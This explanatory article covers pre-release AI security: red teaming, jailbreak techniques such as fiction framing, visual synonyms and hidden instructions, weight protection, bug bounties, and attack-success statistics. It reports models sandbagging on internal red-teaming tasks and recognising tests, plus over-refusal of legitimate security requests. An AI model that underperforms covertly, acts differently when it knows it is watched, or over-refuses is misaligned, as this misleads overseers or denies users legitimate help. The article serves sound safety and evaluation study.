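# Security before AI product release: red teaming, insider threat safeguards and vulnerability reporting

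## The practices and where they come from

Security before AI product release is the work a developer does to find an AI model's weaknesses and keep unauthorized people from obtaining the model. The developer attacks its own model, or invites others to, before customers get it. The developer also guards the files that make up the model against thieves and dishonest staff. Because testing never finds everything, it takes reports from outsiders who notice problems later. Armed forces and software companies used these practices long before chatbots existed. In July 2023 seven leading US companies promised the White House that they would apply them to their most powerful models, and parts of that promise have since become law.

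### Models, weights and two ways to release them

The model behind a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude is a computer program that learns its behaviour from data, rather than having it written line by line. Engineers build a layered network of simple processing units, feed it vast quantities of text and images, and use a training procedure to adjust the strength of each connection until the output improves. The numbers that record those strengths are the model's weights. Developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts. The finished model is a set of files, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run it without the developer.

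Customers rarely use an AI model on its own. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines several models, such as GPT-5, with a chat window, web access and software that screens content. Many protections are in that surrounding software rather than in the model's weights.

Most leading companies keep the weights on their own servers and sell access through a website or a programming interface (API). Users never receive the files, so the company can refuse a request, close an account or push a correction to every user at once. Other developers publish the weights for download, as Meta did with Llama 4 and the Chinese company DeepSeek did with R1. Outside researchers can then examine the model closely, and users can run it on their own machines without sending sensitive data to anyone. But the developer cannot undo publication, because although hosting sites can remove a model, as Bengio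 and colleagues note, copies on private disks survive. A determined user can also train the refusals out of a copy or delete the code that blocks harmful uses.

### The vocabulary

A red team attacks a system as an adversary would, with the owner's permission, and then tells the owner what worked. A shop does this on a small scale when it pays someone to try to shoplift a coat. In AI, the team is often a group of people who type requests to the system, though programs increasingly write the requests instead.

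An AI red team usually tries to defeat a safeguard, which is any measure that stops people from using a model for harm, such as trained refusals, filters or account monitoring. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to give help its safeguards should block. For example, a user who is refused instructions for picking a neighbour's lock might ask instead for a scene in which a burglar teaches an apprentice. That request is a jailbreak if the resulting scene contains working instructions.

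A vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker can exploit, such as a shopping site that displays another customer's order when a visitor changes one digit in the web address. Under a bug bounty, the site's owner pays outsiders who report such weaknesses within published rules, which gives the visitor a reason to report the problem. Insider threat is the risk from people who already have authorised access, such as a bookkeeper who knows the combination of the safe. A system card is the report a developer publishes alongside a model, describing how it tested the model and what it found.

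### What the companies promised in 2023

In *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft*, O'Brien and Miller (2023) named the first seven signatories on 21 July as Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection. The companies agreed to the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, which contains eight commitments on subjects as different as watermarks and climate research. Three of the eight include the four promises that concern security.

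The companies committed to "internal and external red-teaming of models or systems", with help from independent experts. They agreed to give particular attention to biological, chemical and radiological weapons; hacking; models that use tools or control physical equipment; models that copy themselves; and societal harms such as discrimination. They also agreed to publish the results of adversarial tests in a report on each major new model.

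The companies promised to treat unreleased weights as "core intellectual property", keep them in a secure environment, and limit access to "those whose job function requires it". Under the same commitment, each company would set up "a robust insider threat detection program", with protections matching those for its most valuable trade secrets. Because the commitment covers only unreleased weights, a company like Meta may publish its weights whenever it decides to, but it has promised to guard them until then.

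The companies promised either to offer "bounty systems, contests, or prizes" to outsiders who responsibly disclose weaknesses or to include AI systems in their existing bounty programmes. The stated reason is that weaknesses may remain even after thorough red teaming.

Where the promises mentioned particular models, they applied only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", which in July 2023 meant stronger than GPT-4, Claude 2 and a few others. Read literally, they did not cover a new model from a company that trailed the leaders, even if it was that company's best ever. Eight more companies joined on 12 September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability, as listed in the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Their version, the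 White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, covered any model stronger than the signing company's own current best. That closed the gap for the new signatories, but their version also added the qualifier that the list of risks to test applied only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case".

Neither version set a minimum amount of testing, specified a result that would require a company to hold a model back, or assigned anyone to check compliance. O'Brien and Miller pointed out at the time that the commitments did not settle who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account. The signatories intended the commitments to last until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force.

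### What carried over from software security

Very little in the four promises was new. The term "red team" dates from the 1960s, when war-gamers in the United States gave the opposing side red, the colour of the communist states. In June 1997 the National Security Agency played the red team in a surprise Defense Department exercise that included mock cyber attacks. Companies also buy penetration tests, a more routine service in which authorised experts attack a particular network or application to find weaknesses before criminals do. A professional engagement starts with rules on what the testers may touch and a threat model, which describes who would attack and how.

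Restricting access to model weights to people who need them for their jobs applies the old need-to-know rule to a new kind of trade secret. The practice of rewarding outsiders who report vulnerabilities comes from the software industry. It is used alongside coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which the finder reports the problem privately to whoever can fix it and publishes only after a fix or an agreed delay.

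AI developers adopted the names of conventional security practices more fully than the methods. In *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) used an earlier literature review to compare 99 papers on AI red teaming with 69 on conventional red teaming. None of the AI papers reported agreeing terms beforehand, scanning, or exploiting ordinary software weaknesses, and none of the conventional papers described an attack on an AI component. These counts cover only published papers, and company teams may work more broadly than the academic literature suggests. Still, the split is awkward because a real attacker takes the easiest way in, whether through the model or the database next to it.

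### Where AI differs from ordinary software

*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), a study of AI vendors' disclosure policies, contrasts conventional software, which follows instructions a person wrote, with AI systems, which follow probabilistic rules learned from data. An AI system can therefore refuse a request on one run and give a harmful answer to the same request on the next. In a November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio (2025) put the success rate of sophisticated attackers at about half when they had ten attempts at a safeguard.

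If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For that chance to be one half at ten attempts, *p* must be about 0.067. A tester who tried such an attack once would then see it fail about 93% of the time, and might well record the model as safe. An attacker with 100 attempts would succeed at least once 99.9% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, because people learn from each refusal and some requests are harder than others, so these figures are only illustrative. Still, an attack success rate means little without the number of attempts. Models can also behave differently in tests and in real use, and Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish the two more often.

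Flaws in learned behaviour are also harder to repair because there is no line of code to correct. A typical software bug, such as a form that accepts input it should reject, is an isolated mistake that a programmer can often fix with a small change. Sinha and colleagues give the example of adversarial images, which are altered so that a classifier mislabels them. Researchers have studied these for over a decade with little progress on robustness. A developer who learns of a jailbreak can train the model further, add a filter or watch for the trick in users' requests. Each of these makes the attack harder or rarer but doesn't prove that a variant will fail. The same trick may also work on several companies' models, and *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 12 reporting systems, found that the finder usually has to notify each company separately.

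This difference is one of degree. Sinha and colleagues point to Spectre, a class of weaknesses in modern processors that engineers consider unpatchable in general, and to the protocol that routes internet traffic, which is insecure but too entrenched to replace. In such cases the industry blocks known exploits, makes new ones harder to develop and layers several defences. Sinha and colleagues want AI developers to do the same within existing security institutions. Others favour separate disclosure centres and bounties for AI because they think using the old structures would bring the wrong habits into a young field.

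The main difficulty is deciding what counts as a reportable problem. Existing reporting routines work well when an attacker uses a model to run code on a company's server, but poorly for a jailbreak, which may break a content rule without compromising any computer. Longpre and colleagues therefore prefer the word "flaw", which covers any condition or behaviour that allows someone to violate an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. The definition does not require malicious intent or that harm has already occurred.

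Anyone who steals a model's weights has the product itself and can run it without the developer's filters or account monitoring. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025, but they judged that current protection may be insufficient against sophisticated attackers. The research institute RAND grades such protection on a five-level scale, according to how strong an attacker it can withstand.

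### One model from training to release

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, in September 2026. Their release process shows where each practice comes in, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes most of that process.

Pre-training comes first. For a leading model, it takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. The developer has to start protecting the weights at this stage, well before there is a product to test, because it saves copies along the way (checkpoints, which Anthropic calls "snapshots") and someone could steal any of them. Insider safeguards start at the same time, since engineers need some access to do their work. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, a rival model from the same month, lists checkpoint encryption and stricter isolation among the company's precautions.

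Post-training then turns the raw model into an assistant and teaches it to refuse some requests. Testing can start on intermediate snapshots. Anthropic also keeps a "helpful-only" version without any safeguards, which it used, for example, to test how well the model could run an online influence campaign. Testing only the version trained to refuse would understate what someone could do with the model after stealing its weights or jailbreaking it.

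Employees often use a model before the public does. OpenAI evaluated Astra's alignment before internal use and could block that use based on the results. Alignment here means, roughly, whether the model does what its developer intends and no more.

Next the developer builds the system around the model. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, but Fable has extra safeguards in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, and Anthropic reserves Mythos for vetted users. The software around the earlier Fable 5 sent risky requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). It also sent some legitimate scientific work to that model. Red teams have to attack the assembled product too, because a result for one configuration does not apply to the other.

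Anthropic ran most of the evaluations in-house. Outside evaluators received versions of the model with and without harmlessness training, and their findings informed the decision to launch. The system card was released with the model.

After launch, outsiders start reporting problems, and the developer's own monitoring finds more. A jailbreak found in one model becomes a test for the next. OpenAI, for example, checked Astra against jailbreaks from earlier testing periods, which programmers would call regression testing.

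A developer that publishes its model's weights follows the same steps until release, when it loses most of its ability to correct the model. It can release the weights in stages, to progressively larger groups. Bengio and colleagues advise testing beforehand what happens when someone retrains the model to remove its protections. Outsiders can still report flaws after release, and the developer can then publish a better version, but it cannot make anyone switch.

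## How a developer's own red team tests a model

A developer's own red team can test a model in ways that no customer can. It can start before training ends, switch off the filters and make as many attempts as its computing budget allows. The work begins with written decisions, which matter as much as the attacks because a team that hasn't agreed what counts as a successful attack can't interpret its results.

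### Choosing the harms and the attackers

The team first lists the harms it wants to prevent and the people who might try to cause them. The technology news site VentureBeat points out that a phishing gang tries one trick on millions of people, while a state's hackers may try thousands of variations on a single target. The type of attacker determines how many attempts the testers should make, how long their conversations should run and whether the model should have tools.

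Recent attacks also influence how red teams test a model. In November 2025, Anthropic revealed that hackers backed by the Chinese state had used its coding tool to attack about thirty organisations, with the AI doing an estimated 80 to 90% of the work. Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026) cite that case in *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* and advise testing a model as a coding agent that writes and runs programs, since attackers use it that way. All three write for Scale AI, which sells this kind of testing to AI developers, businesses and governments.

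### Deciding what counts as a violation

The topic of a request is a poor guide to the harm it could do. A description of ransomware and a working copy of it are on the same topic, but only the copy can lock a hospital's files. Scale's graders therefore rate the request and the answer separately. They rate the request before they read the answer, because the answer can make the request look more or less malicious than it is. Then they rate how much closer the answer brought the user to causing harm, based on what the user would still have to do. A user who gets working code only has to find a target, but one who gets an explanation also has to write the code.

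Together, the two ratings set a finding's severity at P0 (critical), P1 (high) or P2 (medium). For example, Scale rates a working vulnerability scanner P2 if the user wanted it for their own code, but P0 if the request specified a target to scan. Graders score the whole conversation because attackers often split a job into pieces that each look harmless. Graders also disregard cover stories, such as a claim to be a penetration tester.

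Without an agreed rule for what counts as a successful attack, the two sides can disagree about the same transcript. SecurityWeek reported such a dispute over Claude Fable 5. A researcher claimed to have jailbroken the model, but Anthropic replied that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information that was already public. Providing that information would violate a rule that bans the topic, but not one that bans only answers that help users do something they couldn't already do.

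### Choosing which version to attack

A test result applies to one checkpoint, with one set of safeguards and settings. For its August 2026 updates to GPT-5.6, OpenAI ran safety tests at the lowest reasoning settings customers use, because most use happens at those settings. It ran capability tests at maximum effort to find the upper limit of what the models could do.

Red teams attack the complete product to learn what a customer could make it do. They also attack the model with the filters off, to see whether its trained refusals would hold if someone got past them. To learn what a thief could do with the weights, they test a version with the refusals removed as well, like Anthropic's helpful-only model.

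A team that tests only the complete product could miss a weakness in the underlying model. SecureBio, an outside evaluator, tested whether GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, would help someone evade the screening that DNA-synthesis companies apply to orders. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the complete product refused every request. With the biological filters off, however, an early version of the model refused only 2.1% of requests, although earlier OpenAI models had refused all of them under the same conditions. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request with the filters off. The weakness mattered because a jailbreak might get past the filters and OpenAI might turn them off for trusted customers. SecureBio also measured the ability that the safeguards have to contain by testing a version with neither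 filters nor refusals, which scored 69.8% on the task.

Tests of the model alone can make the product look worse than it is. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests that placed models in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and counted unintended outcomes, such as unauthorised purchases. The older GPT-5.6 Sol caused such outcomes in 18.8% of tests. When OpenAI added the instructions included in customers' versions, which state when the model must ask for approval, the rate fell to 8.0%. For GPT-6 Astra, the rate fell only from 3.4% to 3.0%, so most of its improvement over Sol came from the model itself.

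### Attacking by hand and by program

Human testers bring expert knowledge and can think of approaches that nobody has tried. They might present a request as fiction, pose as a professional or approach a forbidden subject over many turns. But people are slow, and two models are hard to compare if the testers tried different things on each.

In automated red teaming, a program, usually another language model, attacks the target model. The attacker writes a prompt, the target answers, and a grader scores the answer. The attacker then uses the score to write its next prompt. Some developers also train the attacker by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for success so that it gets better at breaking that particular target. The security company Gray Swan has run campaigns of up to 200 attempts against Claude models with an attacker that learns from its failures.

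OpenAI uses an attacking model called GPT-Red both to test its models and to train them to resist attacks. A model trained this way could learn to resist one attacker's methods but remain weak against others. To check for this, OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra a fixed set of prompts about biology, violence and cybersecurity, half of them written by an attacker it had kept out of training. It also tested Astra against attackers that could adjust their approach over several turns. These were also kept out of training and differed considerably from the attackers used in it. Astra resisted better than earlier models in both tests. The fixed prompts probably exaggerate the improvement, because OpenAI had told the attacking models to write prompts that would break its earlier models.

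Automated attacks find serious weaknesses. Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI used them to find universal jailbreaks and then improved its filters to catch more such jailbreaks. But if the attacking model underperforms, the target looks safer than it is. Kovacs (2026) reported in *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks* that Astra had underperformed on safety research tasks, including red teaming, and that OpenAI's monitors mostly failed to detect this.

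### Grading, fixing and testing again

A large automated campaign produces more transcripts than people can read, so another language model usually grades them. If the grader wrongly marks 0.5% of harmless answers as violations, the chance of at least one false alarm over 100 attempts is 1 − 0.995^100, or about 39%, even if the tested model never fails. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) warns of this problem and calls its jailbreak results, including an apparent decline from GPT-5.3 Instant, "directional rather than definitive". Scale has cybersecurity experts judge whether what a coding agent built is dangerous.

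The developer can then retrain the model or change the software around it. In tests without safeguards outside the model, GPT-5.5 Instant gave acceptable answers to 80.6% of difficult prompts about disallowed sexual content, down from 85.7% for GPT-5.3 Instant. OpenAI added such a safeguard to keep graphic material from reaching users. It also trained GPT-6 Astra to support a stricter refusal boundary, which the company can apply to users flagged as potentially high risk.

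After a fix, the team repeats the old attacks to check whether it worked. It also tries new ones, because a good result on the old attacks can be misleading. According to VentureBeat, 89% of outside testers' attacks on GPT-5 succeeded at first, and less than 1% did after two weeks of patches. That is good evidence that OpenAI had blocked those attacks, but much weaker evidence about untried ones.

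### How the number of attempts changes the success rate

Attack success rate can mean the share of individual attempts that succeed, or the share of attacked tasks in which at least one attempt succeeds. The two are the same when each task gets one attempt, but the share of tasks goes up with more attempts.

For *k* independent attempts, each with success rate *p*, the share with at least one success is again 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. In one set of tests, a single attempt against Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, succeeded 4.7% of the time. The table compares the formula's predictions with the rates VentureBeat reported from Anthropic's system card. Its last column comes from a simple model in which some tasks are harder to attack than others.

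| Attempts | Predicted if independent | Measured | Predicted if 37% of tasks never fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38.2% | 33.6% | 34.0% |
| 100 | 99.2% | 63.0% | 63.0% |

The formula is close at ten attempts and far too high at a hundred because it treats all tasks as equally easy to attack. The last column shows the result if 37% of tasks resist every attack and each attempt on the other 63% succeeds about 7.5% of the time. The average success rate at one attempt is still 0.63 × 7.5% ≈ 4.7%. After 100 attempts, attacks have succeeded on nearly all the vulnerable tasks, and the rate levels off at 63%. Real tasks don't fall into two groups, and other mixtures would fit the three numbers as well. But any variation in difficulty makes the formula overestimate the success rate of repeated attempts, because attacks succeed early on the easy tasks and the tasks that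 remain are increasingly the hard ones.

Attempts also affect each other. Repeating a trick that has just failed adds little, but an attacker that learns from refusals improves. The measured curve combines all these effects, so a developer has to run the additional attempts instead of extrapolating from the first.

Figures for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, also fall below the formula's prediction. When the model operated a computer through its screen, attackers who hid instructions in what it read succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt, according to VentureBeat. The formula predicts that attackers will almost certainly succeed within 200 attempts, but the measured rate was 78.6%. Both measured rates are for the model without additional safeguards, which lowered the rate at 200 attempts to 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, none of the 200 attempts against the same model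 succeeded. A company's risk therefore depends heavily on whether it uses the model to write code or to operate a web browser.

### What a test with no successes proves

Attacks can have a success rate above zero even if every attempt in a test fails. If the true rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting that equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. A team that sees no successes in 200 attempts can say, with 95% confidence, only that the true rate is below about 1.5%. At a rate of 1.5%, an attacker with another 200 attempts would succeed at least once about 95% of the time. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 attempts with no successes.

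Even that limit holds only for attacks like those in the test. An adaptive attacker studies the refusals, changes method and keeps whatever works, so the next attack may be of a kind that the test never included. And if 200 attempts were small variations on ten ideas, they provide much less evidence than 200 independent trials. Testing with attackers kept out of training, as OpenAI does, helps, but it still covers only attackers that the developer has managed to build.

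### Scale's study of cyber misuse

In September 2026, Scale tested six models with 1,849 human-written prompts. The prompts covered eight kinds of attacker capability, from reconnaissance to data theft, and 20 tactics for getting a model to cooperate. A language model judged the answers and recorded a violation if an answer served an attack and was specific enough to act on.

The worst performer, a model with published weights, produced violations on 44% of the prompts (about 810). Every leading model with private weights stayed below 16%, and the best two were below 1% (at most 18 prompts). Oathout and colleagues conclude that attackers whom the leading models refuse can turn to a more permissive one.

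With 1,849 prompts, the 44% figure has a margin of error of about two percentage points either way, so the gap between the best and worst models is real for this set of prompts. It is less clear how far the result applies elsewhere. Each test was a single prompt and answer, so the study did not cover the long conversations or coding agents that Scale itself recommends testing. A model that refuses 99% of single prompts might still comply when an attacker keeps trying. The 44% is also one model's result and doesn't represent every model with published weights. Scale wrote the prompts, chose the judge and sells the service, and it has a commercial interest in showing that models need testing. That gives it no obvious reason to favour one developer's model over another's, though some of those developers may be its customers.

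### Refusing legitimate requests

A model that refused everything would score perfectly on every test described so far, but nobody would use it. Refusing a legitimate request is therefore also a failure, and it is common in cybersecurity because defenders need the same tools as attackers. For example, a security team can use a port scanner to find and close open entry points on a network, but an attacker can use the same scanner to find a way in. Oathout and colleagues say that the people who ask AI models for such help are overwhelmingly developers, students and defenders.

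When malicious requests are rare, even an accurate filter blocks mostly legitimate ones. If one in 1,000 security requests is malicious, a filter that catches every malicious request but also blocks 2% of legitimate ones will block about 20 legitimate requests for each malicious one. To measure both missed attacks and wrongly blocked requests, Scale writes four versions of a request on the same topic, each riskier than the last, and checks that the model becomes more cautious as the risk rises.

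Recent models show how hard it is to refuse more harmful requests while also accepting more legitimate ones. Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests in coding tests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but Anthropic found that it also refused more legitimate ones. OpenAI reported that the safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol blocked roughly ten times as much potentially harmful cyber activity as before, at some inconvenience to ordinary users, who could retry a blocked prompt on a weaker model. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra improved on both measures.

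One way to ease the conflict is to let the model give partial answers instead of only answering in full or refusing. OpenAI introduced "safe completions" with GPT-5, training the model to give as much help as its safety policy allows. A question about biology can then get a general explanation without laboratory detail. OpenAI found that this made the model safer than one trained only to refuse, especially on requests with both good and bad uses. Partial answers are also harder to grade, because the grader has to decide how much detail is too much.

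### What the newest system cards report

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, covers GPT-6.2 Astra and a companion model, GPT-6.2 Sol. OpenAI found that jailbreak resistance had worsened in both models and adjusted their refusal boundaries for high-risk requests. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the card, Mowshowitz (2026) credits the company for reporting this plainly but considers the problem only partly fixed. Such regressions are why teams repeat old tests on each new model, even when its predecessor passed them. OpenAI also found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested than GPT-6 Astra had.

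Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 eight days earlier, again as one model with two levels of safeguards (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The tests covered risks including hidden instructions, covert influence campaigns, attempts to escape from restricted environments and help with biological weapons.

*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a biology exercise in which people used Mythos 5.2 on two difficult scenarios. Of the 16 participants working on bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, 13 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with the earlier Opus 5.5. Yet no submission scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic decided that the model had not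 reached its next biological risk threshold. Mowshowitz agrees but objects that it is unclear what score would have changed the decision. The participants' answers are weak evidence on their own, because people can only guess how they would have done without help.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) assesses cyber misuse separately from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its weapons assessment also considers whether the model recognises tests or deliberately underperforms.

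If a model refuses more often when it suspects a test, any developer's red team will measure a lower attack success rate than a real attacker would see. Anthropic's reviewers examined the internal activity of Mythos 5.2 during automated tests. In 43% of the transcripts, they linked signs that the model regarded the situation as a test to a concrete choice it made, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. In a LessWrong post, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) argues that Anthropic gave little indication of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour.

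### Why developers' figures are hard to compare

Two tests of the same model can give very different results. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks that used hidden instructions. On 1,810 attacks selected by Gray Swan, the estimated chance of at least one success within 15 attempts was 8.5%, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Part of the difference between the two Astra results comes from the number of attempts. If each attempt had a 0.21% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 15 independent attempts would be about 3.1%. The rest presumably comes from differences in the attacks and tasks.

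The meaning of a success rate also depends on whether it counts attempts or scenarios. Digital Applied (2026), a web agency's analysis of the Fable 5 system card, lists a success rate of 0.41% for attacks on coding tasks, with 200 attempts per scenario. If that is the share of scenarios broken at least once, the defence is very strong. If it is the share of individual attempts that succeeded, the independence formula implies that an attacker with 200 attempts per scenario would break more than half the scenarios.

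Changes in the tests make even one developer's figures hard to compare over time. Claude Opus 4.5 withstood all 200 attempts in a test of computer use in November 2025, while Opus 4.6 failed 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts three months later. Unless both models faced the same attacks, a reader can't tell whether the newer model was weaker or the attacker was stronger. Tests also become too easy as models improve. GPT-5.1 Instant resisted 56.1% of the attacks in an OpenAI test of hidden instructions, and GPT-5.2 Instant resisted 99.2%. By September 2026 OpenAI had retired that test because recent models did too well on it.

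OpenAI warns that readers should generally not compare scores from its older system cards with newer ones, because it changes its policies, graders and data. Comparisons between companies are also affected by differences in safeguards, reasoning settings and definitions of harm. The most reliable comparisons come from a single tester running the same attacks on every model, with the same number of attempts and the same grader. Even then, the ranking may change with a different group of attackers.

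## How outside experts test a model before release

Developers ask outsiders to test their models in addition to using their own red teams. Outsiders can bring expertise the company lacks and try attacks its staff haven't thought of. They can also check the company's results, which is useful because an internal red team is judging its employer's product.

OpenAI has used outside red teams since it launched the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives four purposes for them: discovering new risks, finding ways around safeguards, adding specialist knowledge and getting an assessment from people who don't work for the company.

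Two older examples from OpenAI show what such testing can find. When red teamers tried the speech feature of GPT-4o, a 2024 model, it sometimes imitated the user's voice without being asked. OpenAI then built safeguards and tests to detect when the model strays from its preset voice. With DALL-E, testers got sexually explicit pictures past the filters by using "visual synonyms", which describe something that looks like the forbidden thing without naming it. A filter that blocks the word "blood", for example, might allow "a pool of red liquid". OpenAI strengthened the filters before release. Repeating old attacks might have caught a weak filter, but it would have missed the voice imitation because that came with a new ability.

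Developers get outside help in four main ways: they recruit individual experts, hire specialist organisations, give government institutes access and sponsor open contests.

### Recruiting individual experts

OpenAI staff begin a red-teaming campaign by choosing the areas to test, based on early results, past problems and how they expect people to use the model. For GPT-4, they gave priority to natural science, cybersecurity and the risk that the model would act on its own or seek power. For DALL-E 3, they were more concerned with misleading images and bias. For each area, staff ask what could go wrong, who would be harmed and who would cause the harm, then use the answers to decide whom to recruit. They also consider testers' languages, locations, ages and education. The experts can then add areas that the staff overlooked.

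OpenAI next decides which version the experts will test. An early version without safeguards shows what the model can do while there is still time to change its training. But such versions are harder to use, may not show everything the finished model can do, and can produce findings that are out of date by launch. Testing the released product shows most accurately what customers get, including account monitoring and enforcement, but it happens after customers already have access.

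To look for unknown risks, OpenAI describes the model to outside experts and lets them explore. To test a known risk, it may tell them which attacker to imitate and how to report results. Experts with programming access can send thousands of prompts automatically, while those using the ordinary chat window see what a customer would experience. A specialised testing page can display several answers side by side. Testers usually record the prompt, the answer, the type of harm, and a severity rating with their reasons for it.

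Staff then compare each finding with the company's policies. If no policy covers it, they have to decide whether to write one or change how the model should behave. The experts may disagree with the company about what is acceptable, but the company makes the final decision.

Campaigns like this are expensive, so OpenAI tries to turn the findings into automatic tests it can repeat on later models. For DALL-E 3, testers found gaps in the handling of misleading images, sexual content and self-harm. OpenAI took their prompts for some of these subjects and had GPT-4 write many more like them. In the finished product, a language model received each user's request and passed a prompt to DALL-E 3. OpenAI used GPT-4 to check whether this intermediary refused or adequately rewrote every request that broke the rules. The range of the resulting test still depended on what the testers had found.

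Some findings lead developers to test for a new ability. Red teamers found that GPT-4 could read and write text in encodings such as Base64, which represents data as ordinary characters. OpenAI then tested whether the model could encrypt or compress a passage so that another model could recover it.

Experts can also judge a model's abilities without trying to break its safeguards. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) calls this expert probing and distinguishes it from red teaming. For GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, biology specialists used a helpful-only model to work through their own scenarios from start to finish. They rated how much the model would help an expert like themselves and how much it would help a novice. The novice ratings are weaker evidence because the specialists had to imagine lacking their own knowledge, whereas they could rate the help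 to experts from direct experience.

### Microsoft's External Red Team Alliance

Microsoft is trying to make this kind of recruitment permanent and more international. Siva Kumar (2026), a member of Microsoft's AI red team, announced the company's External Red Team Alliance (EXTRA) on 27 July in *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*. Siva Kumar argues that no internal team can supply all the languages, regional knowledge and technical expertise that testing now requires.

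One part of the alliance funds 18 university labs on six continents. Some study how people could attack or misuse AI systems, and others study how AI could help defenders. The University of Washington received $25,000 for a lab led by Emily Tseng (Pistorius, 2026, *Professor Emily Tseng's lab receives support through Microsoft's new AI*). The Alignment Research Group at New York University received the same amount for work on the longer-term risks of highly capable models (NYU, 2026). If every lab received that much, the total would be $450,000.

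The gifts come with no conditions on what the labs study or deliver. This protects the researchers' freedom, but it also means the labs don't have to test any Microsoft model. The money may lead to better testing methods in a few years, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone will attack the next product before launch.

The other part of EXTRA is closer to conventional red teaming. Microsoft is building a network of specialists who will join its red team for particular tests. It will choose them for their knowledge of a type of attack, a language, a culture or a technical field. Unlike a contest, the network offers no prizes. The announcement included no findings from the network, so its effect on Microsoft's models is still unknown.

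### Hiring specialist organisations

An organisation that specialises in testing models has its own methods and staff, and it can compare a new model with earlier ones. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, says such organisations can check a company's own evaluations, test the same claims by different methods, or supply skills and labour that the company lacks.

The organisation can check an evaluation by rerunning it with the same prompts and scoring. This can expose mistakes in the original test, or show that a small change in wording alters the result. The Forum suggests concentrating on surprising results and those close to a threshold, where a small error could change the release decision. But rerunning a test can't show that it measures the right thing. A model might score well on microbiology questions without being able to help anyone make a weapon,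 so reviewers also have to ask what the questions measure.

OpenAI used such a review before it published the weights of its gpt-oss models. It had retrained the models to see how dangerous a malicious user could make them in fields such as biology and hacking. Few outsiders had the equipment to repeat the experiment, so OpenAI spent several weeks sharing its methods and results with outside assessors, and it changed the retraining procedure in response to their advice. It published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected others. The assessors could find faults in the method, but they depended on OpenAI to run the experiment correctly.

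More often, the organisation runs its own tests. SecureBio received GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026 and sent preliminary findings four days later, including the missing refusals described earlier. OpenAI supplied updated versions on 6 November, and SecureBio delivered its final report a week later, four days before the public release. The early findings were essential because a single report at the end would have left OpenAI little time to make corrections.

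Before Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, the research group METR tested how far the model could automate AI research. METR's findings were consistent with Anthropic's judgement that the risk was low. An outside test that reaches the same result as the developer adds confidence in that result, even if it leads to no changes in the model.

### Giving government institutes access

Government institutes can contribute knowledge that a company can't get by hiring. The Frontier Model Forum notes that developers may lack the data or expertise to test for risks in classified fields. Developers' reports most often mention the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). These institutes usually test by agreement with the developer, which can refuse. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Anthropic refused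 when AISI wanted to test Mythos 5.1 before release.

In 2025, CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that could carry out tasks for its user. It used this access to learn how the system was built, then attacked the released product and found previously unknown vulnerabilities, according to *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025). OpenAI worked with outside evaluators to fix security problems as they found them.

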